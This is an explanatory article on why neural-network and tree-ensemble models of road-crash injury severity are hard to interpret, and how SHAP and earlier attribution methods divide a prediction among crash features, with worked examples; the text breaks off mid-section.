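# Explaining black-box crash-severity models: why they are opaque, and what SHAP and other feature-attribution methods offer road-safety analysts

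## Crash records, injury scales and the models trained on them

Crash-severity models estimate, from the record of a road crash, how serious the resulting injuries were. Road-safety researchers fit them to police data, often hundreds of thousands of records at a time, to find out why some crashes kill people and others only damage vehicles. Mehdizadeh, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Data Analytic Applications in Road Traffic Safety. Part 1*, cite a World Health Organization estimate of 1.4 million road deaths a year. The traditional tool is regression, whose coefficients a person can read one at a time. Many analysts now prefer neural networks or large collections of decision trees, which can fit more complicated patterns. These models are usually called black boxes because their fitted parameters do not show a person how each factor matters. To recover some account of the factors,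 analysts apply a second method after training, which assigns each factor a share of a prediction. The best-known such method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

Before any of that, a police officer has to fill in a form.

### What the police write down

British police record crashes on the STATS19 form, which the Department for Transport describes in *Reported road casualty statistics* (2025). The collision record has 26 fields, including date, time, grid reference, road details, light, weather and road surface. Each vehicle has a 22-field record covering the vehicle, its driver and its movements, and each casualty has a 14-field record that includes age, sex, home postcode and severity of injury. A two-car crash with one injured person therefore fills 84 fields. The officer can also add up to six contributory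 factors, which give their opinion of what went wrong. The department releases these factors and the breath-test results only to researchers who apply for them, so models built on the open files lack both.

American crash forms are organized similarly. Castellani, Papadovasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting and Explaining Traffic Crash Severity Through Crash Feature Selection*, compiled Ohio's reports for 2017 to 2022 at the same three levels, covering 1,444,011 crashes, 2,280,538 vehicles and 3,069,237 occupants.

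These fields are not equally reliable. Mehdizadeh and colleagues point out that a crash report mixes facts, such as the type of road, with the officer's estimates, such as the weather category, and the accounts of witnesses, who may misremember or have reasons to slant what they say. Castellani and colleagues used the posted speed limit as a stand-in for the car's speed, although the two can differ. They also found records with a "driver" in a passenger seat, or several drivers in one car, and had to repair or discard them.

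A model needs a flat table with one row per case, so analysts have to collapse the three levels into one. *RaX-Crash* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a study of New York City collisions, uses one row per crash. The Ohio team used one row per vehicle and labelled it with the worst injury among its occupants. With either choice, a full minibus has more chances of a "severe" label than a car carrying only its driver, even if both hit the same wall at the same speed.

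### How officers grade an injury

American police forces use a five-level injury scale, often called KABCO after its letters. The definitions below condense the Utah Highway Safety Office's *Injury Severity Levels from Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes and Harmful Event*, which reproduces the national guideline. The last column gives the shares Castellani and colleagues found in Ohio.

| Letter | Level | Typical signs | Share of Ohio crashes |
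|---|---|---|---|
| K | Fatal injury | Death within 30 days of the crash | 0.22% |
| A | Suspected serious injury | Broken arm or leg, crush injury, heavy blood loss, major burns, paralysis, unconsciousness on leaving the scene | 1.05% |
| B | Suspected minor injury | Visible but lesser harm, such as bruises or small cuts | 6.6% |
| C | Possible injury | Limping, complaint of pain, momentary loss of consciousness | 7.1% |
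| O | No apparent injury | No sign or report of harm | 85.0% |

Britain grades casualties as killed, seriously injured or slightly injured. It has no grade for unhurt people because STATS19 excludes collisions without an injury. A collision takes the grade of its worst-injured casualty. According to the Department for Transport's *Road casualty statistics* (2024), a death counts if it occurs less than 30 days after the collision, and the traditional definition of a serious injury covers any hospital admission plus a list of injuries that includes fractures and concussion. In most police forces, officers now choose from a list of 20 injuries, and that choice determines the grade. A severe crash is one in which someone is killed or seriously injured, abbreviated in Britain as KSI.

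The two scales do not match. A driver who briefly loses consciousness may be recorded as a "possible injury" in Ohio but as a serious injury under the traditional British definition, which includes concussion. Except for death, all these grades depend on what an officer can tell soon after the crash. The Department for Transport notes that police tend to underestimate severity, and that the move to injury lists has typically raised the number of casualties recorded as serious. A model trained on data from before and after such a move could easily treat the year or the police force as a risk factor when only the recording method had changed.

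Severe outcomes are rare, but how rare depends on which crashes the data include. In Ohio, K and A crashes make up 1.27 percent of the total, or one crash in 79. Excluding crashes with no apparent injury, as Britain does, raises that share to 8.5 percent. TRL (2026), a British transport research organisation, summarises Britain's 2025 figures, in which 29,918 of 127,883 reported casualties (23 percent) died or were seriously injured. That figure counts people rather than collisions, so it is not directly comparable with Ohio's, but it is a good reason to check what a study left out before interpreting its percentages.

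### How bad, given a crash

Every row in these tables is a crash that happened and that somebody reported. A severity classifier, meaning a model that assigns such a crash to an injury class or gives the probability of a severe outcome, therefore estimates how bad a crash was, given that there was one. It contains nothing about how likely the crash was in the first place. The two quantities multiply:

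severe crashes = crashes × probability that a crash is severe

In a hypothetical example, a busy town junction has 100 crashes a year, of which 1 percent are severe, and a rural bend has five, of which 20 percent are severe. Each site has one severe crash a year, yet a severity classifier would score a crash on the bend twenty times as high as one at the junction. If engineers halved crashes of every severity at the junction, the classifier's output for a junction crash would not change. Mehdizadeh and colleagues stress that researchers estimating crash risk must also study the conditions in which crashes do not occur. Police crash records do not include those conditions. Analysing only crashes can also distort the apparent effects of some factors.

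Crash data also depend on which crashes are reported. British law does not oblige drivers to report a collision to the police if they exchange details, even when someone is hurt. The Department for Transport says that the police hear of only a small proportion of crashes in which a cyclist falls and no other vehicle is involved. If the police hear of these falls mainly when an ambulance comes, falls will look more dangerous in the data than they are.

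### From a record to a probability

The simplest severity classifier in common use is logistic regression, and it works on a scale that matters for everything later, the log-odds. If p is the probability that a crash is severe, the odds are p/(1−p) and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of one half has log-odds of zero. Ohio's 1.27 percent has log-odds of about −4.35. Logistic regression starts from a constant and adds a term for each feature (an input to the model, such as lighting or the driver's age):

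ln(p/(1−p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Suppose, with made-up coefficients, that an unlit road at night adds 0.7 to the log-odds and an unbelted driver adds 1.5. From a starting value of −4.35, darkness alone raises the probability from 1.3 to 2.5 percent, the missing belt alone raises it to 5.5 percent, and the two together raise it to 10.4 percent. Darkness therefore adds just over one percentage point for a belted driver and about five for an unbelted one. The model contains no interaction between darkness and belts, so the difference comes entirely from converting log-odds into probability. People who read results on one scale as if they were on the other will misjudge the size of an effect.

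A decision tree sorts crashes by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the speed limit was above 50 or whether the driver was wearing a seat belt. Each chain of answers ends in a leaf, and the prediction is the share of severe crashes among the training cases that landed there. A single tree is easy to follow but unstable, because a slightly different sample can produce quite different questions.

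Tree ensembles combine the predictions of many trees. In a random forest, each tree is trained on its own random resample of the crashes, each split considers only a random subset of the features, and the forest averages the results. Zhu and colleagues used 300 trees, each up to 12 splits deep. Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. For a yes-or-no outcome, the sum of all the trees is normally a log-odds. XGBoost and LightGBM are widely used gradient-boosting programs. The New York study's XGBoost model used 400 boosting rounds and trees up to eight splits deep, with each tree's contribution shrunk to a twentieth so that no single tree dominated.

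A feed-forward neural network passes the features through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer does the same with the results, and the final layer gives a log-odds or a probability. Training adjusts all the weights a little at a time to reduce the error on known crashes. Without the nonlinear functions, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, as in logistic regression.

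### Scoring a model when severe crashes are rare

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 crashes, 100 are severe, roughly the ratio in the Ohio vehicle data. A classifier flags every crash whose predicted probability of being severe exceeds a threshold.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not severe | 440 | 9,460 | 9,900 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

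Accuracy, the share of crashes classified correctly, is 95.2 percent, but a model that never flagged a crash would score 99 percent. Recall, the share of severe crashes that the model flags, is 60 of 100, or 60 percent. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 60 of 500, or 12 percent.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, the share of non-severe crashes that the model flags (440 of 9,900 here, or 4.4 percent). The ROC curve plots recall against that rate for all thresholds, and ROC-AUC is the area under it. ROC-AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen severe crash gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-severe one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. If the model above gave only two scores, one to all flagged crashes and one to the rest, its ROC-AUC would be 0.78. ROC-AUC is popular for rare outcomes because it does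 not depend on how many severe crashes there are. For the same reason, a model can have a respectable ROC-AUC even when 88 percent of its flags are wrong, as they are here.

ROC-AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. The Brier score measures the accuracy of the probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a severe crash and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. If a model gives every flagged crash that group's true severe-crash rate of 12 percent, and every other crash the true rate for the rest, 0.42 percent, its Brier score is 0.0093. If it gives the flagged crashes 70 percent instead, recall, precision and ROC-AUC don't change, but the Brier score nearly triples to 0.0261.

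### Class weighting and SMOTE

Without any correction for class imbalance, a model trained on such data can score well while ignoring the rare class. Zhu and colleagues' unweighted XGBoost model reached an accuracy of 0.7896 over three classes (no injury, injury, fatal) but a recall of zero on fatal crashes. They then tried class weighting, which makes errors on rare classes count more during training, in their case in inverse proportion to how common the class is. Accuracy fell to 0.7828 and fatal recall rose to 0.0769, compared with 0.0385 for the random forest. These recalls are consistent with finding two and one of the 26 fatal crashes in a test set of 5,000, so the two models differ by a single fatal crash.

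Weighting distorts the predicted probabilities. In the table above, giving the two classes equal total weight means counting each severe crash 99 times. A model that fitted the weighted data perfectly would then give the average crash a 50 percent probability of being severe instead of 1 percent, and the flagged crashes 93 percent instead of 12 percent. The ranking of crashes would stay the same, and the analyst can convert the probabilities back.

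Analysts can also change the data by discarding common cases (undersampling) or duplicating rare ones (oversampling). In *SMOTE* (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique), Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) proposed making new rare cases instead. The algorithm takes a severe crash, finds one of its nearest neighbours among the other severe crashes, and places an artificial crash at a random point on the line between them. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, calls the two real cases the seed and the partner. If the seed driver is 20, the partner is 40 and the random fraction is one half, the artificial driver is 30. This works for age, but much of a crash record consists of categories with no values between them, such as daylight and darkness, or roundabout and one-way street.

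Studies disagree about how much harm resampling does. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets and measured the typical gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. SMOTE widened the gap by only 0.009, but undersampling widened it from 0.008 to 0.395 on a dataset with 70 common cases for each rare one. Liu found that recalibration, a final step that maps the scores back onto observed frequencies, cut the error by up to 66 percent with almost no loss in ROC-AUC. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), which re-ran a range of published clinical prediction tasks, found that resampling often worsened the Brier score and that SMOTE's unrealistic combinations may do damage that recalibration cannot easily undo. These more pessimistic findings seem likelier to apply to crash data, which have many categories and, in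 Ohio, a more extreme ratio than any Liu tested. Castellani and colleagues left the classes in their natural proportions when they drew their training samples.

### What the analyst is after

Police have already graded the severity of the crashes in these records, so a model's predictions matter mostly as evidence that it has captured real patterns. Analysts want to know which recorded factors matter, whether each pushes towards severe injury or away from it, and by how much and on which scale. They also want to know which combinations are worse than their parts, as when darkness matters more on a road without a footway. Logistic regression gives one signed coefficient per term, which covers the first three questions, subject to all the doubts about the data. It covers combinations only if the analyst enters them by hand.

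## Why neural networks and tree ensembles cannot be read like a regression table

A logistic regression table gives each factor its own row, so a road engineer can check it line by line. In *Capturing Road-Level Heterogeneity in Crash Severity on Rural Two-Lane Highways*, Azhdari, Tavakoli Kashani and colleagues (2025) fitted such a model to 19,956 crashes on 100 rural roads in Iran. Someone was hurt or killed in 40.5 percent of the crashes, and the rest caused only property damage. The table shows five of the model's ten coefficients, and its last two columns are calculated from them.

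| Factor | Coefficient (log-odds) | Significant at the 5% level | Odds multiplied by | Change from a 40.5% probability of injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver without a degree | 0.355 | Yes | 1.43 | +8.8 points |
| Night | 0.205 | Yes | 1.23 | +5.0 points |
| Curve | −0.092 | Yes | 0.91 | −2.2 points |
| Male driver | −0.137 | No | 0.87 | −3.3 points |
| Adverse pavement | −0.365 | Yes | 0.69 | −8.4 points |

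The last column shows marginal effects, the changes in probability when one factor changes and the others stay the same. These effects depend on the starting probability. From Ohio's 1.27 percent, for example, night would add only a quarter of a percentage point. When the outcome has several grades, each grade has its own marginal effect, and the effects sum to zero. In *Investigation of injury severity level in truck-related crashes at school zones*, night raises the probability of severe injury by 12 percentage points and of death by 3, and lowers the probability of minor injury by 15.

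Most regression tables also include standard errors, which estimate how much each coefficient would vary from one sample of crashes to another. If the standard error of the night coefficient were 0.04, the usual 95 percent interval would run from 0.13 to 0.28.

The coefficient on adverse pavement is negative, which looks wrong because it links bad surfaces to milder crashes. Azhdari and colleagues could question it because the regression table has a row for pavement. They suggest that drivers slow down on visibly poor surfaces, but they could not test this because their data do not include speed.

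A regression table is simple because the analyst assumed a simple model. For example, *Modeling injury severity among motor vehicle occupants*, a study of Ohio crashes, uses a regression that assumes each factor has a consistent effect at every step up the injury scale. It therefore reports one effect per factor, even if the real effects vary from step to step. Neural networks and tree ensembles don't make such assumptions, so they don't produce a table like this.

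### One factor, thousands of parameters

An analyst can print every weight in a neural network, but none of them is the coefficient for night. A network with 30 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 30 × 64 weights into the first layer, 64 × 64 into the second and 64 into the output. Adding one constant for each of the 129 units gives 6,209 parameters. The night input has 64 weights of its own, and it affects the output through 4,096 paths whose later weights it shares with the other 29 inputs.

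Even a tiny network is hard to read. Jamal and Umer (2020), in *Exploring the Injury Severity Risk Factors in Fatal Crashes with Neural Network*, used nine inputs and a single layer of six hidden units to predict which of 12,566 crashes on Saudi highways were fatal. They printed the final equation, which on the log-odds scale is:

log-odds = 6.84 + 5.80y₁ − 2.86y₂ − 2.70y₃ − 3.61y₄ − 4.46y₅ − 2.74y₆

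It looks like a regression, but y₁ to y₆ are not factors. Each is the output of a hidden unit that mixes all nine inputs. Let vₖ be the coefficient of unit k in this equation, and wₖ the weight of average speed in that unit. With the logistic function that the authors used in their hidden units, a small increase in speed changes the log-odds, per unit of speed, by

v₁y₁(1−y₁)w₁ + v₂y₂(1−y₂)w₂ + … + v₆y₆(1−y₆)w₆

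A reader has to add up six terms, which may differ in sign. The size of each term also depends on yₖ(1−yₖ), which is 0.25 when the unit's output is 0.5 and about 0.05 when it is 0.95. That output depends on the weather, the vehicle type and every other input.

The parameters of a tree ensemble are its splits and leaf values. A thousand boosted trees with 40 leaves each have up to 40,000 leaf values and 39,000 splits. If 30 features shared the splits evenly, speed would appear in 1,300 of them, at many different thresholds. Breiman (2001), who developed random forests, gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F.

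Trees in an ensemble usually split on several features in succession, so they cannot be added together into a separate effect for each feature. If every tree used only one feature, a computer could add all the speed trees into one curve and all the seat-belt trees into one number, however many trees there were.

### No single effect to report

A made-up model with only two trees is enough to show this. Both trees add to a starting log-odds of −4.35.

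- Tree A asks whether the speed was above 50 mph. If not, it adds −0.3. If so, it adds 0.4 for a belted driver and 1.5 for an unbelted one.
- Tree B asks whether the driver wore a belt. If so, it adds −0.2. If not, it adds 0.9 for speeds above 30 mph and 0.2 for lower speeds.

| Speed | Added if belted | Added if unbelted | Effect of the missing belt | Probability of a severe crash, belted | Probability, unbelted |
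|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 40 mph | −0.5 | +0.6 | +1.1 | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| 60 mph | +0.2 | +2.4 | +2.2 | 1.6% | 12.5% |

In a logistic regression without interactions, not wearing a seat belt changes the log-odds of severe injury by the same amount at every speed, although the change in probability varies. In a neural network or tree ensemble, the change in log-odds can also vary with speed, so the model may have no single seat-belt effect.

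The analyst can average the effect over crashes, but the result depends on which crashes are included. With the same model, the average effect is 0.72 in a town where 70 percent of crashes happen at 25 mph, 20 percent at 40 and 10 percent at 60, but 1.51 in a rural county where the shares are 20, 30 and 50 percent.

With two features, an analyst could print the whole table, or fit a regression with an interaction term between speed and belt use. With 30 features there are 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. Trees eight splits deep, such as those Zhu and colleagues used for New York, can combine up to eight features in a single leaf.

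### Many models fit the same crashes

Even if one model could be described completely, another with the same accuracy might use the features differently. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same incident. He trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. With decision trees, removing a random 2 to 3 percent of the training cases could produce quite a different tree with almost the same error.

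Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, gave the idea a formal definition. The analyst chooses a class of models, a reference model and a small tolerance ε. The Rashomon set then contains every model f in the class for which

expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of the reference model + ε

where the loss is a measure of prediction error, such as the squared difference behind the Brier score.

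Crash records make large Rashomon sets likely because many of their fields overlap. Suppose every rural road in a region has a 60 mph limit and every urban road has a lower one. Of three otherwise identical models, one adds 1.0 to the log-odds for a 60 mph limit, another adds 1.0 for a rural road, and the third adds 0.5 for each. All three give the same prediction for every crash in the data, but they imply different answers about whether speed limits matter. Their predictions would also differ for a rural road with a 30 mph limit. Real overlaps are usually less complete, but hour and light condition, or road class and speed limit, come close.

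Regression has the same problem, but it gives more warning because standard errors swell when two features carry nearly the same information. The coefficients still depend on which features are included. When Azhdari and colleagues cut their regression from ten variables to five, ROC-AUC fell only from 0.638 to 0.618. The coefficient for adverse pavement kept its sign but went from −0.365 to −0.565.

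*An explainable multi-task deep learning framework for crash severity prediction* (Xiao and Duan, 2025) compares five models, three of them neural networks, on individual crashes in Chinese police data. For one crash, all five predicted the number of injuries correctly, but each ranked a different factor first: the intersection, the vehicle type, the road condition, the driver's short experience and the driver's sex. Average accuracy across the three severity outcomes ranged from 60 to 67 percent, so part of the disagreement may come from some models being worse than others. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) compares the ten best models on each of 81 simulated datasets. Their accuracy was nearly identical, yet one feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin,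 2025) explains why this matters for learning about the world from a fitted model: if many models are equally good, the analyst cannot determine which of them generated the data.

### What the analyst can no longer check

In *Big Data, Traditional Data and the Tradeoffs between Prediction and Causality*, Mannering, Bhat and colleagues (2020) explain that such methods are called "black boxes" because it is hard to tell how specific elements influence the predictions. They also doubt whether these methods can show causes. In practice, analysts lose several of their usual checks on a model.

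Without a single coefficient for each variable, analysts cannot compare its sign with engineering knowledge. If the effect of pavement had been spread over 6,209 weights, the odd minus sign in the Iranian study would have been invisible. Analysts also lose the standard error. They can retrain a network on resampled crashes and record how much its predictions move, but there is no pavement coefficient to put an interval around. Interactions are harder to list as well, because an ensemble may contain thousands that nobody chose.

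Errors in the data are also easier to miss. One of Jamal and Umer's nine inputs was damage to fences, barriers, poles and signposts at the site. This is a post-crash variable, known only after the crash and partly a result of its force. As expected, damaged poles and signposts were associated with fatal outcomes. A reader can spot this problem in a list of nine inputs, but with a hundred, the accuracy it adds could easily be mistaken for a real improvement.

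Miscoded values can hide in the same way. Suppose a police force enters 99 when a driver's age is unknown. A regression treats these drivers as very old, and the age coefficient may look odd enough for someone to investigate. A tree can isolate them with a single split at 98 and use "age unknown" as a clue, perhaps because drivers who flee the scene have no recorded age. The model then predicts well, but more because of how ages are recorded than because of age itself. In Xiao and Duan's study, the top factor behind one model's injury prediction for another crash was that the driver's sex was unknown.

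### Attempts to look inside before SHAP

Breiman advised analysts to aim for predictive accuracy first, even if the model is opaque, and then try to understand it, since a model does not have to be simple to provide reliable information. Road-safety researchers mostly followed that order. Neural networks entered the field early, and Abdelwahab and Abdel-Aty's *Development of artificial neural network models to predict driver injury severity* (2001) applied them to 1997 crashes in Central Florida.

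**Sensitivity analysis** varies one input at a time and records how the output changes. *Identifying significant predictors of injury severity in traffic accidents* (Delen, Sharda and Bessonov, 2006) split a five-level injury scale into yes-or-no problems and trained neural networks on 30,358 police-recorded crashes. It then used sensitivity analysis to rank the factors for each level, and found that a factor's importance changed with injury severity.

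Jamal and Umer started from one base crash, on an expressway in clear weather, and varied each feature in turn. Making it a pedestrian crash raised the probability of death by around 70 percent, but only 58 of their 12,566 crashes involved pedestrians, and the method gives no uncertainty estimate for that figure. The base crash was also unrealistic, with 2.78 lanes and 1.44 vehicles, because they used averages. A different base can give a different estimated effect. In the two-tree model, removing the seat belt adds 0.4 to the log-odds at 25 mph and 2.2 at 60 mph.

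**Rule extraction** turns a model into if-then statements. Each path from the top of a decision tree to a leaf is a rule, such as "if the speed was above 50 mph and the driver wore no belt, the crash is probably severe". The analyst keeps the rules that cover enough crashes and predict well. Jamal and Umer cite work by de Oña, López and Abellán (2013) that extracted rules from police reports in this way. For a neural network or an ensemble, the analyst can train one small tree to imitate the model's predictions and read that tree instead. Reading the ensemble directly would mean reading up to 40,000 rules. The small tree's rules describe the original model only as well as the tree imitates it, and they are also subject to the instability that Breiman found in single trees.

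**Impurity-based importance** is a by-product of growing trees. A group of crashes is impure when it mixes severe and non-severe cases. A common measure for two classes is the Gini impurity, 2p(1−p), where p is the share of severe crashes. Suppose a tree splits 1,000 crashes, 100 of them severe, by belt use. The drivers were unbelted in 200 crashes, 60 of them severe, and 40 of the other 800 crashes were severe. The split reduces impurity by 0.02, from 0.18 to a weighted average of 0.16. A feature's importance is the total of such reductions, weighted by the share of crashes that reach each split and averaged over the trees.

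Xiao and Duan's impurity ranking put driving experience first for fatal crashes, but impurity importance has no sign, so the ranking does not show whether experience raises or lowers the risk. Impurity importance also favours features with many possible thresholds, such as age, because they offer more chances to find a split that looks useful in the training data.

**Permutation importance** works with any model. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, so that each crash gets another crash's value for that feature, and measures how much the predictions get worse. Breiman did this for random forests, using the cases left out of each tree's training. Fisher and colleagues divide the loss after shuffling by the original loss. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the loss.

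The ratio can be misleading when severe crashes are rare. The earlier hypothetical classifier flagged 500 of 10,000 crashes, with accurate probabilities and a Brier score of 0.0093. If its flags came entirely from one feature, shuffling that feature would remove all of the model's skill, yet the Brier score would rise only to 0.0105, a ratio of about 1.1. Overlapping features cause a different problem. In a dataset of 155 hepatitis patients, Breiman found two highly correlated variables that each gave the same accuracy alone as both did together. If a model uses two such features, shuffling one leaves much of the information available through the other, so both can look less important than they are.

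Fisher and colleagues also proposed reporting the lowest and highest ratio across the Rashomon set instead of one model's value. This deals with multiplicity directly, but they left the calculation for neural networks as an open problem.

**Partial dependence plots**, which Wang and colleagues credit to Friedman (2001), do show a direction. To plot the effect of speed, the analyst sets the speed to 25 mph in every record, leaves the other fields alone and averages the model's predictions, then repeats this at other speeds:

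PD(s) = average over all crashes i of f(speed = s, other features of crash i)

Partial dependence creates some impossible crashes, such as a 60 mph collision in a car park. It also hides variation between crashes. In the two-tree model, it gives averages of 0.72 and 1.51 for a missing belt, although the effect ranges from 0.4 to 2.2. If a factor raises severity on some roads and lowers it on others, the partial dependence curve can be flat.

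An analyst may also want to explain one particular crash, but changing one factor at a time does not give shares that add up to the total difference. In the two-tree model, the log-odds are 2.9 higher for an unbelted driver at 60 mph than for a belted driver at 25 mph. For the belted driver, raising the speed alone adds 0.7 and removing the belt alone adds 0.4, which leaves 1.8 unassigned. For the unbelted driver, lowering the speed alone subtracts 2.5 and adding the belt alone subtracts 2.2, a total of 4.7, which is 1.8 more than the actual difference.

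## How SHAP divides one prediction among the features of a crash

In the two-tree model, changing one factor at a time either left 1.8 of the 2.9 difference in log-odds unassigned or exceeded the 2.9 by 1.8. An analyst can avoid both results by changing the factors in sequence. If the speed rises first, it adds 0.7, and removing the belt then adds 2.2. If the belt is removed first, that adds 0.4, and raising the speed then adds 2.5. Either sequence accounts for the whole 2.9, but the factor changed second gets the larger share, and nothing about the crash favours one sequence over the other. Averaging the two sequences gives 1.6 for speed and 1.3 for the missing belt. SHAP extends this averaging to any number of features.

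### Shapley's rule

The averaging rule comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups of players share what they earn together. According to Hart's *Shapley Value* (2008), Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. A game consists of n players and a payoff v(S) for every possible group S, called a coalition. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". If the players enter a room one by one in random order, and each receives the amount by which their arrival raises the payoff, a player's value is the average of that amount over all possible orders.

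As a formula, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = sum over all coalitions S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what player i adds to S. The first bracket is the weight, and it is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. There are n! orders in total. The members of S can arrive in |S|! different orders, and the players who come after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. With three players, the weight is 2/6 when i arrives first, 1/6 for each of the two cases in which one particular player is already there, and 2/6 when i arrives last. The weights always sum to 1.

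SHAP treats a model's prediction for one crash as a game whose players are the crash's features. The payoff v(S) is the average prediction when the analyst fixes the features in S at this crash's values and lets the others vary. If every feature is fixed, the payoff is the model's prediction for this crash, and if none is fixed, it is the baseline, which is the average prediction over a chosen set of background crashes. A feature's SHAP value is its Shapley share of the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

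### One crash worked in full

An invented model predicts the probability that a crash is severe. The crash in question involved high speed, an unbelted driver and night-time.

| Features fixed | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| High speed | 0.18 |
| No belt | 0.20 |
| Night | 0.12 |
| High speed, no belt | 0.40 |
| High speed, night | 0.22 |
| No belt, night | 0.23 |
| All three | 0.46 |

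SHAP divides the difference, 0.46 − 0.10 = 0.36, among three features. The features can be added in six orders, and each row of the next table shows the split for one order.

| Order of arrival | Speed adds | No belt adds | Night adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, belt, night | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Speed, night, belt | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Belt, speed, night | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Belt, night, speed | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
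| Night, speed, belt | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Night, belt, speed | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.153 | 0.168 | 0.038 |

The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For speed:

φ(speed) = 1/3 × (0.18 − 0.10) + 1/6 × (0.40 − 0.20) + 1/6 × (0.22 − 0.12) + 1/3 × (0.46 − 0.23)
= 0.0267 + 0.0333 + 0.0167 + 0.0767 = 0.153

Before rounding, the three shares sum to exactly 0.36. The missing belt gets the largest share, 16.8 percentage points, which is a weighted average of the changes in the table that come from fixing the belt feature. Those changes raise the predicted risk by between 10 and 24 points, depending on which features the analyst has already fixed. Speed and the missing belt add 8 and 10 points to the baseline separately, but 30 together. The Shapley rule divides the extra 12 points equally between them, so the two shares alone don't reveal that the factors reinforce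 each other. SHAP interaction values, an extension of the method, separate out the joint part.

### Why this division and not another

Štrumbelj and Kononenko, among others, had already applied Shapley values to predictions when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave SHAP its name. They showed that six existing explanation methods all had the same form, a constant plus one number for each feature. They then adapted a result from game theory to prove that only one method of this form has three properties:

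- **Local accuracy.** The baseline plus the shares equals the model's prediction for the crash. Changing one factor at a time fails this test, as the unassigned 1.8 showed.
- **Missingness.** A feature that is absent from the input gets a share of zero. In a later version of the proof, the rule covers any feature that never changes the payoff.
- **Consistency.** If the analyst replaces the model with one in which a feature adds at least as much to every coalition, that feature's share does not fall.

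Consistency, the least obvious of the three properties, rules out the shortcut of following a crash down a decision tree and crediting each change in the average prediction to the feature at that split. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues call the results Saabas values, after the person who proposed them (*Explainable AI for Trees*, 2019; journal version 2020).

Suppose that half of all drivers are fast, half are unbelted, and the two are unrelated. A tree splits on speed first and predicts a risk of 8 percent for fast, unbelted drivers and zero for everyone else. Along the path of a fast, unbelted driver, the average prediction goes from 2 to 4 to 8 percent, so speed gets 2 points and the belt gets 4. A second model adds one percentage point to the risk of every unbelted driver and splits on belts first. The average then goes from 2.5 to 5 to 9 percent, and the belt gets only 2.5 points, even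 though the second model relies on belts more than the first did. Shapley values give the belt 3 points in the first model and 3.5 in the second. Impurity-based importance has the same weakness as the path method, because it also credits features in the order the tree splits on them.

Lundberg and Lee's proof takes the payoff as given. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that researchers define the payoff in several ways, with very different results, and conclude that the uniqueness claim is therefore meaningless. That seems too strong, since the proof still rules out other divisions of the same payoff. But the proof justifies only the division, so an analyst who cites it still needs to justify the choice of payoff. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, argue that the payoff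 SHAP uses can produce misleading scores even for very small models.

### What it means to leave a feature out

A fitted classifier needs a value in every column, so an analyst cannot delete the speed and ask for a prediction. SHAP keeps the original model and fills the columns of the removed features with values from background crashes. Versions of SHAP differ in which background crashes they use. Retraining on every subset of features instead would require about a billion models for 30 features, and the result would describe those models, not the original.

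The **interventional** version fills the open columns from all background crashes. The **conditional** version uses only background crashes that match this crash on the fixed features. Tree A from the two-tree model shows the difference. It adds −0.3 to the log-odds at 50 mph or less. Above 50 mph, it adds 0.4 for a belted driver and 1.5 for an unbelted one. Suppose the background is 1,000 crashes, 200 of which happened above 50 mph. One hundred drivers were unbelted, and 40 of them were driving above 50 mph, twice the average rate. The crash to explain involves an unbelted driver at 60 mph.

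| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff, nothing fixed | −0.116 | −0.116 |
| Payoff, speed fixed | 0.510 | 0.620 |
| Payoff, no belt fixed | 0.060 | 0.420 |
| Payoff, both fixed | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| SHAP value of speed | 1.033 | 0.908 |
| SHAP value of no belt | 0.583 | 0.708 |

The third row accounts for most of the gap. When the belt is fixed and the speed is open, the interventional version uses the share of fast drivers among all crashes, 20 percent. The conditional version uses the share among unbelted drivers, 40 percent, so part of its attribution to the missing belt reflects the link between being unbelted and driving fast.

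With stronger overlap, the two versions measure different things. In the previous section's example region, every rural road has a 60 mph limit, every urban road has a lower one, and three models make identical predictions on the region's data. If half of the crashes are rural, the SHAP values for a rural crash are as follows.

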